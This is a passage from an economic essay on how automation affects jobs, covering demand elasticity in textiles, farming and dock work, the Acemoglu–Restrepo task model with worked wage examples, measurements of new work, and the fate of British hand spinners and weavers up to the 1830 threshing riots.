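Imports could also explain the later losses, so Bessen (2017) compared actual employment with what his curve implied if imports had played no part. By this estimate, better machinery combined with weak growth in demand accounts for 71% of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80% of the steel jobs. It accounts for only 35% of the textile jobs lost after 1995. By then Americans were buying clothes sewn abroad from foreign cloth, and the domestic clothing factories that had bought from American mills were closing.

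### Farming

Demand for food levels off sooner than demand for cloth, because people can eat only so much. In 1857 the statistician Ernst Engel published figures showing that richer households spend a smaller share of their income on necessities, a pattern economists call Engel's law. Better-off people buy more meat, which takes extra grain to produce. But much of their extra food spending goes to factories, shops and restaurants, and little reaches farms.

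Output per worker grew almost as fast on American farms as in the cotton mills. According to estimates that Bessen (2019) cites, it grew by 2.4% a year for maize, 2.3% for oats and 2.6% for wheat between the middle of the nineteenth century and the first decade of the twentieth. Over 55 years, those rates multiply output per worker by between 3.5 and 4. Yet farming's share of employment fell while the number of jobs in textiles rose sharply. The difference in productivity growth is far too small to explain such different outcomes, so demand must account for most of the gap.

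Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, according to Autor's 2015 article on why there are still so many jobs. The workforce grew from about 29 million to about 142 million over that century, so the number of farm workers fell from roughly 12 million to 3 million. The population rose from 76 million to 281 million, which left one farm worker for about every hundred Americans in 2000, compared with one for about every six in 1900.

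Tractors, better seed and fertiliser all contributed to this. To keep 12 million people on farms at the productivity of 2000, American farmers would have had to sell about four times as much as they did. They already exported a great deal, and people would not have eaten four times as much bread at any plausible price.

### Containers on the docks

Until the 1950s most manufactured goods crossed the sea as loose crates, sacks, barrels and bales, which dockers loaded in gangs. Men on the quay piled goods onto a sling or pallet, and a crane or winch swung the load over the ship. Another group in the hold took the goods off and packed each piece by hand, tightly enough that nothing would shift in a storm. Gangs at the destination port reversed the process.

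Cranes had already taken over the heavy lifting without removing the dock gangs. The shipping container removed most of the gangs because goods no longer had to be handled separately at the port. A factory or warehouse packs the steel box, a quay crane moves it between truck and ship in one lift, and nobody opens it until it reaches the customer or a depot. The port still needs a crane driver, other drivers, mechanics and people to secure the boxes. Workers still pack goods by hand, but mostly away from the port, and many of them are outside the dockers' unions.

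On the American West Coast, the employers and the union negotiated over this change before it was fully under way. Their contract restricted how much a sling could carry, the size of a gang and how often dockers handled the same goods. The union gave up those restrictions in *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* of 18 October 1960, reproduced by ILWU Local 19. Employers could now change working methods and use labour-saving devices, as long as they followed the safety rules.

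In return, the union obtained guaranteed employment for its existing members and large increases in pay and benefits, according to the labour-history site Labor Arts. The employers were in effect buying out the work rules. The deal was good for men already on the register but offered nothing to those who might have joined later.

Some longshoremen (American dockers) thought the agreement was a bad bargain even for union members. In its introduction to an interview with Herb Mills, a former officer of the San Francisco branch, *Mechanization on the Waterfront* (Carlsson and Stallone, 1996) describes the agreement as submission to a faster pace of work and to new divisions among longshoremen.

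Trade grew greatly over the following decades, but the gangs did not return. The port of New York and New Jersey had more than 30,000 longshoremen in the mid-1950s and only a few thousand by the 2000s. Britain's national register of dockers, kept from 1947 until 1989, held more than 70,000 names in the early 1950s and fewer than 10,000 at the end, although the country was by then trading far more goods.

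Cheaper cargo handling could not create enough demand to save these jobs, because handling is only a small part of the price of the goods people buy. Suppose it makes up 5% of the price of a bicycle, and containers cut both the handling cost and the labour needed by 90%. The bicycle becomes 4.5% cheaper. Even with a price elasticity of demand of 2, sales rise by only about 10%, while each bicycle needs a tenth of the dock labour, so employment on the quay falls by 89%. For the price cut alone to save every job, the elasticity would have to be about 50.

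Trade grew by far more than 10%, because incomes rose, governments cut tariffs, and containers saved time and reduced theft as well as handling costs. But it didn't grow fast enough to offset the fall in labour per ton. Total tonnage can also exaggerate the work available, since much of it is oil, ore and grain, which ports move by pipe or conveyor with very few people.

### The 2025 contract

Dockers on the American East and Gulf Coasts have since bargained over automating the cranes themselves. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike for three days in October 2024. They returned to work after employers agreed to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, according to Fortune (2025), but the two sides still had to settle the terms on automation. Nearly 99% of those voting approved the final contract in February 2025, Fortune reported.

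The employers' alliance, USMX, has published the full contract, which runs until 2030. Ports may not build fully automated terminals or handle containers with fully automated equipment, meaning equipment "devoid of human interaction". They also may not use remotely operated cranes to load and unload ships. An employer that wants other new technology must first negotiate staffing with the local union. If they don't agree within 120 days, the dispute goes to a joint committee, and then to an arbitrator if the committee fails too. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers.

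The hardest argument was over the gantry cranes that stack containers in the yard. Ports may install more of them, and operators may run them from a distance, but an operator must control the load as it moves to or from a ship or truck. When a port is serving ships and trucks at the same time, each crane needs its own operator. As with elevators that kept their attendants, cranes that do more of the work themselves save no wages during those hours.

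Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* contrasts these terms with the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, where driverless trucks and cranes have replaced all the human operators.

The two sides had disagreed about demand as well as technology. USMX argued in *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that modern equipment lets ports handle more cargo and so creates union jobs. According to Recycling Today (2025), Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, replied that 95% of the work these yard cranes do is already fully automated and that the employers' aim was "job elimination".

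The employers' argument is stronger for one port than for the whole coast. If Savannah becomes cheaper and quicker, shipping lines can move there from Charleston, so demand for one port's services may be quite elastic. But if every port on the coast installs the same cranes, most of that gain disappears. The coast can then gain cargo only from ports elsewhere or from Americans buying more goods, and cheaper yard work will hardly affect how much they buy. The union negotiates for the whole coast, so it had good reason to doubt the promise of extra jobs.

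Older clauses in the contract deal with jobs already lost to containers. Since 1960, employers have paid a royalty of $1 a ton on container cargo that union members did not pack or unpack. The royalty for workers' pay supplements later doubled, and another was added for health care. These payments give dockers a share of the savings but do not bring back the work.

### Can anyone know the elasticity in advance?

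Economists usually estimate elasticity from past price changes, most of which are small. If cloth has varied between $7 and $8 a yard, they can see from sales records how customers respond in that range. Those records are little help in predicting the response at $1, which could be very different, as in the village example. A machine that multiplies output per worker by ten can push the price far below any in the trade's records.

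New uses make forecasting harder. Cheap steel went into products that nobody made when steel was expensive. Bessen (2019) admits that past forecasts of technological unemployment consistently missed major new applications and sources of demand. Machine makers can misjudge demand too. International Harvester badly underestimated sales of its cotton picker.

Sometimes cheaper production offsets job losses in a way that a study of how customers respond to prices would miss. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in a typical American city bank branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, according to Bessen (2015). That made branches cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened 43% more of them. Together, the two changes imply 7% fewer tellers in cities, compared with 35% fewer if the number of branches had stayed the same.

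Bessen (2017) tried to test whether demand makes a difference today, expecting computers to help employment more in services than in manufacturing, where he thought customers were closer to having enough. Between 1984 and 2007, heavier computer use was associated with employment growth about 1% a year faster outside manufacturing, and with job losses of about 3% a year within it. But when he allowed for fixed differences between industries, computer use was associated with weaker employment growth in both groups. In another check, meant to rule out the possibility that growing industries simply bought more computers, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The results partly support his expectation, but they vary too much with the method to be used for forecasting employment in a particular trade.

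This applies only while the machine still needs people. If it takes over the whole job, as automatic controls did with the elevator operator's, extra sales create no work for that occupation. Bessen limits his argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets may fill up and machines may become able to replace more occupations completely.

Even without a reliable number, we can often tell whether a trade is more like early car-making or the docks by looking at how many people want the product but can't afford it, and how much of its price the machine can remove. Parcel sorting looks very much like the docks. At a labour cost of $30.50 an hour and Gérard's average speed of nearly 1,300 parcels an hour, putting a parcel on the belt costs less than 3 cents. Even a robot that cost nothing would barely change the price of a delivery, so it would do almost nothing to increase the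 number of parcels. Sorters may still benefit if online shopping keeps growing for other reasons.

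## Displacement, productivity and new tasks across a whole economy

A warehouse that replaced its parcel sorters with cheaper robots would save money even if it handled no more parcels than before. Either its customers would pay a little less or its owners would earn a little more, and they would spend some of the extra money on other people's work. Whether workers as a whole gain or lose depends on how the work this spending creates compares with the work the robots took.

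*The Race Between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) presents the best-known model of these effects. It includes only tasks, not jobs or trades.

### A line of tasks

All the tasks in an economy can be lined up in order and numbered from N − 1 to N. The line is one unit long, so a stretch of 0.01 is one per cent of all tasks. The order reflects *comparative advantage*, which means that the further along the line a task is, the less other output the economy gives up by having a person do it instead of a machine. Machines therefore do the tasks up to some point I, and people do the rest.

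In the simplest case, the price elasticity of demand for every task is 1, so buyers spend the same amount on it whatever it costs. Each one per cent of tasks then earns one per cent of national income. The *labour share*, the part of income paid to workers, is the length of the stretch that people do:

labour share = N − I

Suppose N is 10 and I is 9.4. Tasks run from 9 to 10, and machines do the first 40% of them. People do the other 60% and earn 60 cents of every dollar, which is roughly the labour share in the United States. The average wage is:

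wage = (N − I) × output ÷ number of workers

When firms automate a little more, I moves up the line. This has two effects on the wage. The *displacement effect* is the fall in demand for labour when a task passes from people to machines, and it makes N − I smaller. The *productivity effect* is the rise in demand for labour in other tasks when cheaper production lets output grow. Putting the two together gives the condition for wages to rise or fall:

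change in log wage, per unit of I = ln(worker's cost ÷ machine's cost) − 1 ÷ (N − I)

Both costs are for the same amount of the task that firms are about to automate. A small change in the log of the wage is almost the same as the percentage change in the wage. The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect.

The logarithm appears because output in this simple case is an average across tasks, each weighted by its length on the line. If one per cent of tasks become ten times cheaper, buyers get ten times as much of them, but total output grows by only 2.3%, a factor of 10^0.01.

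Suppose firms automate another one per cent of tasks with machines that cost 30% less than workers. Output grows from 100 to 100.36. The labour share falls from 60% to 59%, so workers get 59.2 instead of 60, and their wages fall by about 1.3%. If the machines cost a tenth as much as workers, output grows to 102.3. Workers get 59% of that, or 60.4, and their wages rise by about 0.6%.

In the model, wages adjust until everyone has work, so any fall in demand lowers pay. In a real economy, it would also cause some job losses.

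### Why a barely better machine is worse for workers

Both machines in this example take the same tasks away from people, so the displacement effect lowers wages by about 1.7% in either case. The cheaper machine leaves buyers with much more money to spend on the tasks that people still do. With a labour share of 60%, a machine has to be about 5.3 times cheaper than a worker before wages rise, but a firm will buy it for any saving.

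Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call machines that are only slightly better than people "so-so technologies" in *Automation and New Tasks*. A Digit robot at half its current price would be one, since it would save a warehouse only about 5% on a single shift. If machines that saved this little took over one per cent of all tasks, wages would fall by about 1.6%, because the productivity gain would offset very little of the displacement effect.

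The mechanical cotton picker's effect on wages depends on the field. A saving as large as the one at the Hopson plantation, across 1% of an economy's tasks, would raise wages slightly. The smaller saving on an average field would lower them by about 1%.

The smaller the labour share already is, the cheaper a machine has to be, relative to a worker, to keep wages from falling. At a labour share of 80%, a machine that is 3.5 times cheaper than a worker leaves wages unchanged. At 40%, it has to be about 12 times cheaper. So even if past automation raised wages, the model gives little reason to expect that more automation will.

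### More machines and new tasks

These results assume a fixed number of machines. After machines take over the new tasks, the existing stock has to cover 41% of tasks instead of 40%, so machines become scarcer and earn their owners more. That encourages people to invest in more machines, which raises wages because machines and workers are complements across tasks.

If investment continues until the return on machines is back to its old level, owners earn no more per machine than before, so the whole saving goes to workers. A saving worth 0.36% of output then raises wages by about 0.6%, because wages make up about 60% of costs. The table shows this calculation for machines that take over one per cent of tasks.

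| Machine's cost compared with a worker's | Wage at first | Wage after investment catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% less | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| 30% less | −1.3% | +0.6% |
| 81% less | about 0 | +2.8% |
| 90% less | +0.6% | +3.8% |

In the last column, even so-so machines raise wages a little, but the gain could take a long time to arrive. For the machine that is 30% cheaper, the economy's stock of machines has to grow by nearly 5% to turn a wage loss of 1.3% into a gain of 0.6%. The labour share also stays at 59%, however much people invest.

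Only new tasks bring the labour share back up. When a new task appears at the top of the line, N rises, and the oldest task at the bottom, which a machine was doing, drops out. If one per cent of tasks are replaced like this, people do 61% of all tasks instead of 60%, and wages rise by about 1.7%, plus whatever the new tasks add to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. If firms also automate one per cent of tasks in the same year, displacement and reinstatement cancel, and workers keep the productivity gain.

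In *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) note as an example that in the decades when railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced men carrying cargo on the docks, the same changes created work for engineers, machinists, repairers, conductors, managers and financiers. The new tasks that Atack and colleagues found inside the factories of the 1890s are a smaller-scale example of this.

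### American labour demand before and after 1987

Because nobody can observe I and N directly, Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 paper inferred how they had moved from the way American industries divided their income between workers and capital. If an industry's labour share fell by more than changes in wages and machine prices could explain, they counted the difference as displacement. If it rose by more, they counted the difference as new tasks. They then added up the industries to see what had driven the total pay of American workers, adjusted for population.

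| Effect on total pay, % a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the first forty years the effects of displacement and new tasks cancelled each other almost exactly, and pay grew about as fast as productivity. After 1987 the displacement effect was twice as strong as the effect of new tasks, especially because of automation in manufacturing. Over thirty years this gap reduced the demand for labour by about 10%.

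Slower productivity growth took 0.9 percentage points a year off pay growth, while the gap between displacement and new tasks widened by only about 0.3. If displacement had sped up because machines had become much more productive, productivity growth should have sped up too. So-so automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity little, would fit the figures better, though productivity growth can slow for many reasons unrelated to machines.

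The method has two weaknesses. It counts any fall in the labour share that prices don't explain as displacement, so it could attribute the effects of weaker unions or higher profit margins to automation. It also assumes that within any five years an industry either automates or creates new tasks. If an industry did a lot of both, the two effects would cancel out in the estimates, so the true effects are probably larger than those in the table.

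Restrepo, who helped to build the model, concluded in a 2023 review of the research that displacement effects have wide qualitative support. But the finding that automation can cut demand for particular workers does not depend on this decomposition alone, because researchers have tested for it more directly in studies of industrial robots.

### Counting new work

The decomposition detects new tasks only by their effect on the labour share. Jeffrey Lin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, looked for them individually in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009). He compared successive editions of the job-title lists that government agencies use to classify work, and used the agencies' notes to remove titles they had only renamed or recoded.

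Of the 30 job titles the census listed under network and data communication analysts in 2000, 29 were new since 1990, including chat room host. Lin had no count of the people holding each title, so he assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If a tenth of the titles were new, he counted a tenth of the occupation's workers as doing new work.

By this method, 8.5% of workers in 1980 had jobs that were not on the 1965 list. In 1990, 8.2% had jobs missing from the 1977 list, and in 2000, 4.4% had jobs missing from the 1990 list. The lower figure for 2000 is not good evidence that new work was becoming rarer, because Lin had to switch to a different list for the last period and the gaps between editions varied.

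In their 2016 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo used Lin's data to link new job titles to job growth. Between 1980 and 2007, an occupation whose share of new titles was ten percentage points higher at the start of a decade grew about 5% faster over the next ten years. They calculated that the extra growth in occupations with new titles made up about half of American employment growth in the period.

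That calculation compares the actual economy with one in which every occupation grew only as fast as those with no new titles. It would overstate the contribution of new work if workers in the growing occupations would otherwise have found jobs in other occupations. Growth may also lead to new titles, as people in a fast-growing occupation specialise.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) provides the longest series, tracking new work from 1940 to 2018. It relies on how the US Census Bureau updates its index of about 35,000 occupation titles. People describe their jobs in their own words on the census, and clerks look up each description in the index. When several people write in something that fits no existing title, the clerks pass it to managers, who decide whether to add it.

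In the 1900 census both Wright brothers gave their occupation as bicycle merchant, and in 1910 both gave it as "Inventor, aeroplane". By 1950 enough people designed aeroplanes for "Airplane designer" to enter the census index of occupations. Later editions added mental-health counsellors (1970), fingernail technicians (2000), wind turbine technicians (2010) and cybersecurity analysts (2018).

Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index with the previous one, using software to match similar wording and then checking by hand. They ignored "software applications developer", for example, because the index already had "software developer". They estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work.

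Some of these jobs already existed in 1940. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but restaurants had employed people to recommend wine long before that. Many of the new titles describe work that used to be too rare to list, or a speciality within an old trade, such as an electrician who installs solar panels. The 60% therefore includes both new tasks and old ones that many more people now do for a living.

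The estimate could also be too high or too low. Autor and colleagues assumed, as Lin did, that workers were spread evenly across titles. Lin tested this on a 1971 survey that recorded workers' exact titles and found that new titles held more workers than old ones, so the method would undercount new work. When Autor and colleagues ran a similar check on the complete 1940 census, the number of people in new titles rose less than one for one with the share of new titles, which suggests some overcounting. The true figure could easily be 50% or 70%, either of which would still be a very large part of the workforce.

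Even a perfect count would measure only half of what the model requires as input. The Census Bureau rarely removes job titles that nobody uses any more, so its index records new tasks but not the tasks that machines have taken over.

### Which inventions create work

Autor and colleagues used patents to study that missing half. They used software to measure how close in meaning the text of every US patent for an invention issued from 1920 to 2018 was to two descriptions of each occupation. The first was the occupation's list of job titles, which shows what it produces, and the second was a government dictionary's description of the tasks its workers perform.

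A patent counted as *augmentation* if it was close in meaning to an occupation's titles, because it probably improved or extended what the occupation offered. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails was matched to beauty workers. A patent counted as *automation* if it was close in meaning to the occupation's tasks. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine was matched to postal workers this way. A patent could count as both or neither.

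Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles, and their employment and total pay grew. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and employment and total pay shrank in the occupations they affected. Occupations that attract one kind of patent usually attract the other too. This makes the findings more convincing, because they can't come simply from inventors concentrating on growing occupations.

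Inventors might still have been responding to an occupation's growth in ways this comparison misses. The researchers therefore predicted the flow of patents from breakthrough inventions made twenty years earlier, which later demand could hardly have caused, and the results still held.

New work also depended on demand. Occupations that faced more competition from Chinese imports gained fewer new job titles, while those that served growing age groups gained more. Demand helps to explain the new jobs in personal care, where there were few inventions to create them.

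Matching patents to jobs by wording is bound to make mistakes, and the category of automation is broad. A wash-and-wear coat reasonably counts as automation for laundry workers because it saves them work, although it is not a machine and nobody in a laundry uses it. Autor and colleagues also found signs that automation has cut demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not raised it more strongly. They warn that their measure is too rough to settle this, though the result agrees with the decomposition.

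### Does the balance correct itself?

The basic model shows how wages change when N or I changes, but nothing in it makes N rise as fast as I. In the full version, Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore added inventors who choose whether to develop machines for existing tasks or create new tasks for people, depending on which is more profitable.

Their argument for self-correction depends on prices. If a burst of automation shifts one per cent of tasks to machines that do them 30% more cheaply, wages at first fall by 1.3%, and the return on machines rises by nearly 3% as demand for them grows. Labour is then about 4% cheaper relative to machines, so it becomes more profitable to develop a new product that needs workers and less profitable to develop another labour-saving machine. Investment later brings the return on machines back down, but by then the next task to automate is one at which people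 are relatively better, which also discourages automation.

In the model, this pull is strong enough to keep the two kinds of invention growing together, and it eventually returns the labour share to its old level. It requires all of the following:

- Inventors have to respond to profit. Research that follows fashion, military needs or what engineers find interesting may not shift when labour becomes cheaper.
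- The cost of inventing each kind of thing has to stay the same. If automation becomes permanently easier to invent than new tasks, the economy settles at a lower labour share and stays there.
- Machines cannot become too cheap. If the cost of using them falls far enough compared with wages in the long run, firms automate every task and no stretch of the line is left for people.

The first condition is probably the easiest to meet, at least roughly. The second matters most for judging a new wave of machines, but it is very hard to check during the wave, because a run of good automation ideas and a lasting improvement in the ability to automate would look the same for the first ten or twenty years. In a research brief on the same model, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) admit there is "no guarantee" that the correction is powerful enough.

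The American figures don't show whether the economy corrects itself. Displacement and new tasks nearly balanced for forty years before 1987, as they would in a self-correcting economy, but that could also have been luck. Over the next thirty years, new tasks made up for only half of displacement. If the economy does correct itself, either it does so very slowly or one of the conditions stopped holding.

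When workers earn more than they could elsewhere, invention can also shift towards automation. Suppose a port pays dockers $40 an hour, they could earn only $25 elsewhere, and a machine that does the same work costs $35 an hour. The port saves $5 an hour by using the machine, but the economy loses $10, because it spends $35 to free a worker who produces only $25 in the next job. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that where wages include a premium like this, firms in a free market automate too much and create too few new tasks.

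The model also assumes that people start out ahead of machines in every new task. In their 2016 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo used this assumption to answer the economist Wassily Leontief, who had compared workers with the horses that engines replaced. They argued that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new, complex work. The assumption has held for most new tasks so far. If machines could take up a new task as soon as somebody thought of it, N would keep rising without raising the labour share, because I would rise with it.

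### Who gets the new work

In the simplest version of the model, all workers are alike, so a person who loses one task can take up any other. Acemoglu and Restrepo also built a version with more and less skilled workers, in which inequality rises both when automation speeds up and when new tasks arrive. This is because automation tends to replace less skilled workers, while more skilled workers are better placed to do complex new tasks. Over time, new tasks can become standard enough for less skilled workers to learn, which narrows the gap.

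Lin found that workers in the newest occupations in 1990 and 2000 earned over 30% more than others of similar age, education and background. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* attributes the premium to scarce skills and reports that it shrinks as more people acquire them. The premium is four times larger for new work that comes from technology than for other new work, and it lasts longer.

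The occupations in which new work appears have changed, however. Between 1940 and 1980, new work was spread across occupations in much the same way as existing work, including the middle-paid factory and office jobs that many people without a degree held. After 1980, according to Autor and colleagues, most of it was in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. People with a degree moved from new middle-paid jobs to new professional ones. For people with no more than a high school education, new jobs in personal and health care mostly replaced new jobs in factories, construction and offices.

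The share of jobs in new work also varied by place. In 2000 it was highest around Washington, San Francisco, Raleigh-Durham and Austin. Lin found that new work tended to appear in cities that already had many graduates and a wide mix of industries. Few of the towns that had depended on a single mill or mine fit that description.

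## What happened to the workers whose tasks were taken

The British cotton industry employed about 427,000 people in 1831 and 455,000 in 1862. Between those dates it lost nearly all of its 240,000 hand-loom weavers. Factories hired enough people to offset the loss, but the early ones hired mostly women and children, while most of the remaining weavers were men. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) uses these estimates, made by the statistician George Wood, to show how machinery affected British workers.

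The total number of jobs doesn't show who holds them. How much a machine harms someone also depends on when in their life it arrives. A person already in the occupation has to find other work or accept lower pay, while a person still at school can choose a different occupation. These two groups fared quite differently when telephone operators' work was automated in the United States, the case researchers have measured most carefully.

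### Hand spinners

Before the 1770s, spinning was probably the largest occupation in Britain outside farming. Women and children spun wool, flax or cotton into yarn on a wheel at home, and the merchant who supplied the fibre paid them by the amount they spun. The economic historian Joyce Burnette writes that it could take ten spinners to keep one hand-loom weaver supplied with yarn.

Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that Britain had about 700,000 spinners around 1770, or 8% of its population. Humphries and Schneider had earlier estimated, from the country's supply of fibre and the amount a spinner could process, that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners by 1750. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since many women spun part-time, stopping for the harvest and resuming in winter, when farms had little other work for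 them.

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795 it took 300 hours on a power-assisted mule, a factory machine with rows of spindles. Cotton spinners lost their work first, because cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine. Wool and flax spinners lost theirs over the next few decades.

Modern History Sourcebook's *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning, 1794* excerpts a pamphlet from about 1794 whose writer had visited counties where machines had ended hand spinning. A labourer's wife and four children had been able to earn six or seven shillings a week by spinning, and now the family had only the father's pay. The writer reckoned that 20 girls at machines did the work of 2,000 women and children. That was probably a large exaggeration for the jenny described, which had 50 spindles to a beam, since a 24-spindle jenny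 only about tripled a spinner's output. But the best cotton mules had already passed the writer's ratio of 100 to one.

Factory spinners in the 1790s earned about twice what hand spinners had typically earned over the century, according to Humphries and Schneider, but few hand spinners could get the jobs. The first mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and south-western Lancashire, far from most of the women who had lost work. The mills offered little to husbands, so families had little reason to move there. Many mill owners filled the jobs with orphans from parish poorhouses instead. Families in the farming counties came to depend on men's wages before those wages were high enough to support them, and many turned to parish relief.

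Nobody collected unemployment figures, so Schneider pieced together the decline of spinning from more than 200 written sources. Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, reported spinning in more than half of the places he gave information on. In 1834 the commissioners investigating poor relief asked parishes about work for women. Of the 1,563 that replied, 14% had none and 34% had little or irregular work. Schneider also compared the places that appear in both sources. More than 40% had spinning around 1770, but none reported it in the 1830s, when half had little or irregular work for women.

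The 1834 survey can't separate the effect of the machines from the effect of a fall in farm work over the same period. Parish officials also had a reason to stress hardship, because they were explaining why relief cost so much. But several of them blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it, so the machines may well have been a major cause.

Cotton weaving grew too little to absorb most of Britain's spinners. By Wood's estimates, Britain had 108,000 cotton hand-loom weavers in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820. Even if every additional weaver had been a former spinner, they would have made up fewer than one in five of the 700,000 spinners. Weaving probably did absorb many spinners in Lancashire, the area studied by the older historians who held that the spinners' trouble was brief because weaving took them in. Acemoglu and Johnson largely repeat that view.

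The next generation of women did not do much better. In 1851 the textile factories employed less than 1% of the British population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning helps to explain why women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. It is hard to trace the effect of one machine over so long a period, and many other things kept women out of paid work, but the effect on the daughters of spinners in the farming counties seems clear enough.

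### Hand-loom weavers

Spinning machines ruined the hand spinners but made weavers prosperous for a time, because the cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand. From about 1780 to 1800 a weaver could earn as much as 40 shillings a week, perhaps for four days' work. Weaving took little money to start and was easy to learn, so thousands of people took it up. Allen argues that the high earnings also brought this prosperity to an end, because they raised the value of the labour a power loom would save and so made even a rather poor one worth developing.

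| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Their weekly pay | Factory weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s | few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 6s 3d | 56,000 |

For 25 years, hand-loom weavers' pay fell while the number of weavers grew and then held steady. The number then fell to 135,000 by 1839 and 40,000 by 1850. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. After rent and loom repairs, the 12 shillings left 7s 9d for food, clothing and everything else.

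The timing suggests that the power loom explains only part of the collapse, though Acemoglu and Johnson consider it the main cause. In 1813 Britain had 2,400 power looms and 212,000 hand-loom weavers, and the early machines were hardly faster than a hand loom. Yet Acemoglu and Johnson's average wage for the whole cotton industry implies that hand-loom weavers' pay had already fallen by about 30% between 1806 and 1815. Many new weavers were entering the trade in those years, which must also have lowered pay. The power loom's effect is much clearer after 1820. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver, and by 1833 at least 100,000 power looms were in use.

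Factory workers earned more than hand-loom weavers from about 1815, but a hand-loom weaver had little chance of a factory job, whether or not he wanted one. In 1820 there were 11,000 factory weaving jobs for 240,000 hand-loom weavers, and mill owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Some historians put the weavers' staying at the hand loom down to pride. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, described families who worked together at home, talked and sang at the loom, and ate when they chose, all of which they had to give up to become mill "hands".

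Weavers could not bargain for a share of the savings either. Until 1824 the law forbade workers to join together to seek higher wages, and before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote. Weavers petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage but did not get one.

### The pause in British wages

For decades, the benefit of cheaper cloth to other workers did not outweigh the weavers' losses, partly because clothing took up only about 8% of a working family's budget. In a 2009 article, Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester in the 1840s. Allen argues that the new industries needed a great deal of capital, so profits took most of the gain until investors had built up enough capital. This resembles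 the delay in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where wages can fall at first and recover once investment catches up.

How long the pause lasted is a matter of dispute. Three economic historians have calculated how much real wages rose between 1815 and 1851.

| Historian | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 21% |
| Robert Allen | 25% |
| Gregory Clark | 51% |

Clark and Allen nearly agree about money wages, so their estimates differ almost entirely because of prices, above all the price of bread. Clark thought that bakers had changed the quality of their loaves, so he worked out the price of good bread from the price of wheat. Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf of legally defined quality. Allen's method looks better, because the ratio of bread to wheat prices can change for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper milling, and Clark has no direct evidence that bread got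 worse.

All three find that real wages barely rose before 1815. Machines were one reason, but Britain was also at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, bad harvests made grain expensive, and the population was growing faster than ever before. Even on Clark's figures, a labourer who started work in 1780 would have spent most of his working life without seeing the gains. Hand-loom weavers' real wages fell sharply whichever price index is used.

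### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he wrote that his opinion had changed considerably and that workers were right to think machines often harmed them.

He explained why with an example. A capitalist spends £13,000 on wages each year. His men produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessaries, and he keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he sets half of the men to building a machine, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500. After he takes his £2,000 profit, £5,500 is left to pay wages the following year. The capitalist is as rich as before, but he can employ only 42% as many men.

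The harm in this example comes from the money that the machine ties up. Ricardo thought that cheaper goods would in time let capitalists save more and hire again, and he did not want the government to discourage machinery. But he argued that nothing guarantees workers against a loss in the meantime. In a private letter of 1821 he went further and wrote that if machinery could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labour.

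Economists have long thought that Ricardo got the idea that machinery could harm workers from John Barton, who published a similar argument in 1817. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that Ricardo read Barton's argument that year and rejected it. They think events changed his mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on the Poor Laws, which heard a great deal about workers who could not live on their wages. In August 1819, soldiers broke up a huge protest meeting in Manchester attended by many weavers.

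This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Ricardo's example concerns a farmer who also runs a workshop, and nobody has found a letter in which he credits the weavers. He could also have come to accept Barton's reasoning gradually. Acemoglu and Johnson's broader conclusion doesn't depend on his motives. They argue that automation raises wages when it comes with new tasks or enough hiring elsewhere, and when workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. In their view, Britain met neither condition until well into the nineteenth century.

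### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

In the grain counties of southern and eastern England, men spent much of the winter beating wheat from the straw with flails. Horse-driven threshing machines, which a Scottish millwright had developed in the 1780s, took over that work during and after the wars with France. Winter was the worst time to lose a farm job, and many villages had already lost their spinning work. In late August 1830, labourers in Kent began smashing the machines. As the unrest spread across the south and east, people burnt hayricks and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

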